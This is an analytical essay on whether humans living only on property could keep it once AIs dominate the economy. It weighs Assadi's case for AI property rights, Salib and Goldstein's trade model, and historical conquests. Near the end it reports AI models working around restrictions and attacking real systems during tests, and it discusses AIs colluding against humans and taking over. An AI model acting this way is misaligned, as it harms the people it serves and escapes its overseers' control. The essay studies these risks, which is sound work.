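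Davidson accepts that a state might stop serving its citizens once it no longer needs their work. But he argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the officials in charge would still be human, and that it is hard to see how they would lose power too if their AIs were properly aligned. Political power would then be concentrated, as he expects economic power to be. He also thinks the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could agree among themselves to avoid a disaster, especially if honest AI advisers warned them.

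Kulveit replied that government AIs would probably serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge, who often already act more like its servants. If the AIs did obey one person, such as the American president, the country would have turned from a republic into a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight this. Davidson asked why officials would not see such a loss of control coming and change the AIs' goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state would ignore the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AIs take over.

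Davidson's questions are hard to answer if alignment works as well as he supposes, and they weaken the case that every human would lose power. But they give an ordinary shareholder much less reason to think her property would be safe. A human ruler with an obedient automated police force could take her shares as easily as an AI could, and would not need her for anything either. The ruler might well leave her alone, out of sympathy or because her holdings were too small to bother with, but she could not make the ruler do so.

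## Would AIs have reasons of their own to respect human property?

A shareholder whom no government needs might still keep her property if AIs had their own reasons to respect it. Hanson suggested one such reason in 2010, which is that breaking entrenched contract law might unravel contracts that the robots themselves depend on. In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026), Guive Assadi proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages, make contracts and own things such as land and shares, so that they too would lose out if property stopped being secure. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs.

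Assadi regards property as a convention that lets many agents coordinate. It settles who sleeps in which house, and it gives a restaurant owner a reason to clean the floors. It works even if owners dislike one another or some are much stronger than others. For example, the other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to take all of Alaska's non-federal property, worth roughly $1 trillion, and they would easily win a war. Split among about 340 million people, that would be about $3,000 each. Assadi thinks the biggest reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less.

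Assadi uses War Communism as an example of what happens when owners have this fear. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and banned private trade. Assadi told Daniel Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also in a civil war, so these figures overstate the policy's effect, but Lenin abandoned the policy within a few years.

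On this view, AIs that owned property would see a seizure of human property as a threat to their own, so humans could safely live on income from their property alone. But Alaskans and Russian peasants both worked. A retired shareholder has no work to withhold, so she couldn't respond to an expected seizure the way a peasant does, by planting less grain.

### Do people have to be useful?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to have property and contract rights, but they assume that AIs will keep wanting human labour. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 units of value. Each side gets 3,000 if both keep the peace and 1,000 if both attack.

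Enforceable contracts would let humans and AIs trade instead. Each trade earns each side only 3 units, but after 1,667 trades a side has gained more than it could by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, meaning that later gains count for less, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. This is too optimistic. If each trade were worth 0.1% less to an AI than the one before, all its future trades together could never be worth more than

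3 / 0.001 = 3,000

and attacking would pay better. Their numbers are only illustrative, but an impatient AI might never find peace worthwhile.

The trades also need to continue, so people must have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because her half hour is worth $500. A vastly capable AI might likewise pay people to look after its servers if it were short of computer chips, since people don't need chips to live. If it were short of energy, it would do better to take the energy that keeps people alive.

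This gives a pure rentier little protection. She could sell her land to an AI that valued it more than she did, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that once AIs had bought the resources they wanted, peace would again depend on human labour. Assadi's argument is more useful to the property-rights objection because it doesn't depend on AIs hiring anyone.

Filan doubted that AIs would have reason to respect human property if humans produced nothing. He suggested that AIs could then take property only from those who do nothing useful, so an AI with a job would have no reason to worry about losing its own.

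Assadi answered that every AI may become obsolete. The weakest kind of AI may be useful today, but one day it will have savings and no work, like humans. It would therefore be unwise for it to help establish a rule that the useless can lose everything. Assadi compared this to human retirement, but didn't want to rely much on the comparison because people have special norms about the old.

Filan pointed out that engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, so an AI might expect to stay useful forever. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too, and Filan replied that evolution did not design human brains for this.

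Assadi argued that even if the best AIs never become obsolete, they might still have reason not to rob humans. If they did 60% of the work and weaker AIs did 40%, the weaker ones might respond to the robbery by striking or demanding higher wages. Filan objected that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the dead AIs' computers, a benefit that no human conqueror has had. Assadi thought that the weaker AIs might destroy their computers first, and that an economy would always need small, cheap AIs for simple work. Nobody knows whether any of this is true, but the argument only requires that enough AIs, not all of them, fear obsolescence and are able to retaliate.

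### How afraid would AIs have to be?

A made-up calculation, which is not Assadi's, gives a rough idea. Suppose that humans hold a fraction *h* of all wealth and AIs hold the rest. If the AIs seize the human part, they divide it in proportion to what each already owns, and each spends its portion at once. But the precedent creates a chance *q* that an AI will later lose everything it owned before the seizure. For every dollar it owns, an AI gains *h* / (1 − *h*) dollars and can expect to lose *q* dollars. Ignoring any fall in output, fear deters the seizure only if

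*q* > *h* / (1 − *h*)

| Human share of wealth | Gain for each $100 an AI owns | Chance of later loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | More than 1% |
| 20% | $25 | More than 25% |
| 50% | $100 | No chance is high enough |
| 99% | $9,900 | No chance is high enough |

If an AI saved what it seized and could lose that too, the chance of loss would only have to exceed *h*, but this is still 50% when humans own half of everything. AIs would also have less reason to seize human property if doing so reduced output, especially when humans own little. If humans held 1% of wealth, a fall of just over 1% in the value of what AIs already owned would cancel the gain.

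AIs' fear of being robbed next therefore protects people less the more they own. Humans own almost everything now, and at the growth rates used earlier, their share would fall from 99% to half in 23 years. This fear alone would not deter AIs at any point in those years, so humans would have to rely on AIs being too weak to win or not wanting to rob them.

The chance of later loss, *q*, also depends on how AIs would understand the seizure. If they took it to mean that any outnumbered group can lose its property, every AI would have reason to fear losing its own. If they took it to mean that humans can't own property, no AI would, because nobody would mistake an AI for a human. Such a clear distinction drives *q* towards zero, and then even 1% of the world's wealth is worth taking.

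### Rules that would leave humans out

Assadi considers three rules that AIs might prefer to the current system: property only for AIs, property only for those with superhuman skill at coordination, and property for a single superintelligence. He thinks none of them is likely to replace the current system.

His argument against a rule that only AIs can own property is that most ways of dividing the world into two groups never lead to a war. He expects coalitions that mix humans and AIs, or conflicts among AIs, and he thinks today's AIs share much of human culture. In his view, denying AIs rights is what would set them against humans as a group. He compares this to slave revolts, such as the one in Haiti, whose first emperor ordered the killing of the French there in 1804.

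AIs could plausibly have their own reasons to respect human property while humans and AIs own companies together, because robbing one AI's human partners would harm the AI as well. This would be less plausible if AIs mostly traded with one another, because they could then agree to respect one another's property but not humans'. There is some evidence that AIs can take one another's side. Anthropic lists protecting another model among the ways a model may act against a user's instructions. This suggests that AIs may easily distinguish between AIs and humans, though it is a long way from joining together against humans.

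A rule that favoured superior coordinators might also leave humans out because AIs found them too slow and limited to deal with, just as humans don't make contracts with ants. Assadi borrowed a reply from the writer Katja Grace, that people would gladly pay ants to clean the insides of pipes if ants could understand the offer. Humans and AIs, unlike humans and ants, can talk to each other. He added that a man selling ice cream on a beach may understand nothing of Amazon's corporate structure, yet Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. Filan replied that many animals seem to understand not wanting to be killed, and people kill them anyway. Assadi answered that animals don't themselves follow a rule against killing. In the Amazon example, a government would also punish the company for stealing the ice cream, so the example shows that property can be secure despite a great difference in skill, but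 not that the more skilled side would choose to respect it.

Assadi doesn't expect AIs to coordinate perfectly either. They might hide what they can do or be unable to bind their future selves. They could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement between them, but one side might hide a back door in it. This is only somewhat reassuring, because robbing humans would take much less than perfect coordination.

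Having many AIs carries a risk of its own. Filan suggested that each AI might have, say, a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property even if it was unwise, and that others would have less reason to hold back once one had done it. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and hoped that AIs would police one another. They might do so if they saw the first theft as a threat to themselves.

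### How fast AI improves

Assadi's argument fails if one AI becomes so powerful that it needs nobody else. Such an AI would have no trading partners to scare off and no reason to fear that its own property would be seized next. Assadi thinks this would take a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

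From recent history, Assadi thinks *r* is about 50% likely to be above 1 for AI. But AI companies have also been adding chips and data, and during an explosion the number of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to produce their own data. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10%. (In the interview he gave the same range for a different risk, a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement if AIs do get property rights, and guessed that it would be about twice as high if they don't.)

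Newer evidence makes the first estimate look low. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this largely on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when other developers' models were included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

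METR estimated how fast one company's models were improving while its supply of chips could still grow, whereas Assadi estimated the chance of a future explosion with a fixed supply. Progress could double in speed even if *r* was below 1. But AI already seems to be speeding up AI research considerably, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

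The speed of AI progress matters even if several companies advance together. Assadi told Filan that many AIs improving quickly would be less dangerous than one, but still worse than gradual progress. His plan depends on AIs spending years earning, saving and trading under human law before they become much more capable than people. If they became that capable within a few years, they would probably still own very little, so they could gain a lot by seizing human property while risking little of their own.

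### What conquerors took

Past conquests give some idea of how a much stronger society treats a weaker one's property. Assadi argues that conquerors have rarely taken everything. Spain made the Aztec royal family nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. He also tells a story about the Mongols, who planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the country into pasture until an adviser persuaded them to tax it instead.

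In these cases, conquerors spared people who were useful to them. The Chinese survived because they could pay taxes, and Assadi himself says the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because it made Mexico easier to run. Humans living purely on their property would not be useful to AIs.

Assadi thinks the colonization of Tasmania came closest to a total expropriation that made sense for the colonists. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years earlier, and by his account its small population had lost many technologies by the time Europeans arrived around 1800. The Tasmanians had no government for the colonists to negotiate with. The colonists killed many of them in a short war and moved most of the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. Assadi thinks AIs would be less likely to treat humans this way because humans and AIs would start out under the same law, with a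 smaller gap between them. If the gap later grew as large, humans would depend entirely on that shared law.

President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up intensive farming, after which they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokee went some way towards joining the American system by adopting modern farming and a similar government. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and under President Andrew Jackson the US government broke its treaties with them and sent them to Oklahoma.

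Assadi considers the removal irrational, because other tribes learned not to trust the United States and fought harder. That may be so, but it still happened, even though the Cherokee had done much of what Jefferson asked. White Americans didn't fear for their own farms, because they could see that the government was taking land from Native Americans, a group they didn't belong to. That distinction is the clear line from the calculation, and it held even though both sides were human.

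### Taking property by law

Fear of economic ruin may stop AIs from taking everything but still let them take a good deal. Argentina and Hungary took pension savings from millions of people without causing anything like the collapse under War Communism. Jefferson's plan would have taken most of the land but not everything, and Assadi told Filan that it was economically rational, though he did not call it just. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue in a world with AIs, and says humans might end up with less than they were supposed to get.

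AIs might not have to break any law to take human property. Salib and Goldstein discuss the reverse danger, that human governments could tax AIs so heavily that their property rights meant very little. They think this could be avoided even if AIs had no vote. Immigrants and foreign companies often can't vote, yet few governments tax them that heavily, because doing so would forfeit the benefits of trade.

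A human rentier couldn't count on this, because taxing her would end very little trade. Suppose AIs wrote the tax code and taxed all land at its value to AIs, who could fit several hundred server racks in a small flat. Every owner would pay the same rate, so no AI would have to worry about being singled out next. AIs could pay the tax from what the land earned, but many humans could not. An AI that hoped to retire might object, but it could move its savings into shares and live on a computer somewhere cheap, while a person would still need space and food.

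AIs could also get property by consent. A far more capable trading partner might persuade people to sign contracts they would later regret, and a court that respected contracts would enforce them. Consumer protection laws exist partly to prevent this, but somebody would have to keep them up to date.

### Do AIs obey rules?

Hanson hoped for law-abiding robots, which could mean robots that obey the law because they fear the consequences or because they want to. Salib and Goldstein favour relying on consequences. An AI that owns nothing can't pay a fine, but one with money and a licence to trade could lose both. They contrast this with *Law-Following AI* (2025), in which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should train AIs to want to obey the law. AIs trained successfully in this way would respect a person's property even if stealing it were safe and profitable, but they might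 also obey a law that took it away.

Present training does not reliably make AIs respect human property. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, and that in most cases they had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In earlier incidents, models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. When Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

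Anthropic calls this behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The incidents are even weaker evidence about Assadi's argument, because these models had no property of their own to protect. But the incidents are evidence against assuming that an AI will treat a rule as binding when the rule interferes with its task.

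### The cost of giving AIs a stake

Under Assadi's proposal to give AIs property rights, people could own land, data centres and the companies that make AIs, but not the AIs themselves, much as nobody may own slaves now. Companies would have to recover the cost of training an AI from a share of its wages or from what it chose to pay them. Assadi thinks this would encourage companies to build AIs that want to pay. Filan replied that if companies could make AIs willing to hand over their wages, they could also make AIs do whatever people wanted, so human property would hardly need the protection of AI property rights. Assadi expects the first AIs to be easy to align but thinks later ones may drift from human values, and he wants AIs to have property rights by then.

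He also expects AIs to end up controlling most property whatever humans decide, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. Salib and Goldstein worry that an AI could use its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer gained anything from peace. They suggest forbidding AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, or from investing in weapons or political influence.

Limits on AI wealth would be harder to combine with Assadi's argument. The more AIs own, the more they have to lose from a general attack on property, and the less they have to gain by robbing humans. But this makes human wealth safer only as it becomes a smaller share of the total, which is relative disempowerment. If a government capped AI wealth so that humans kept 60% of the total, AIs' fear that their own property would be taken next would no longer be enough to protect that 60%. The government would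 have to defend it by force or rely on AIs that did not want to take it.
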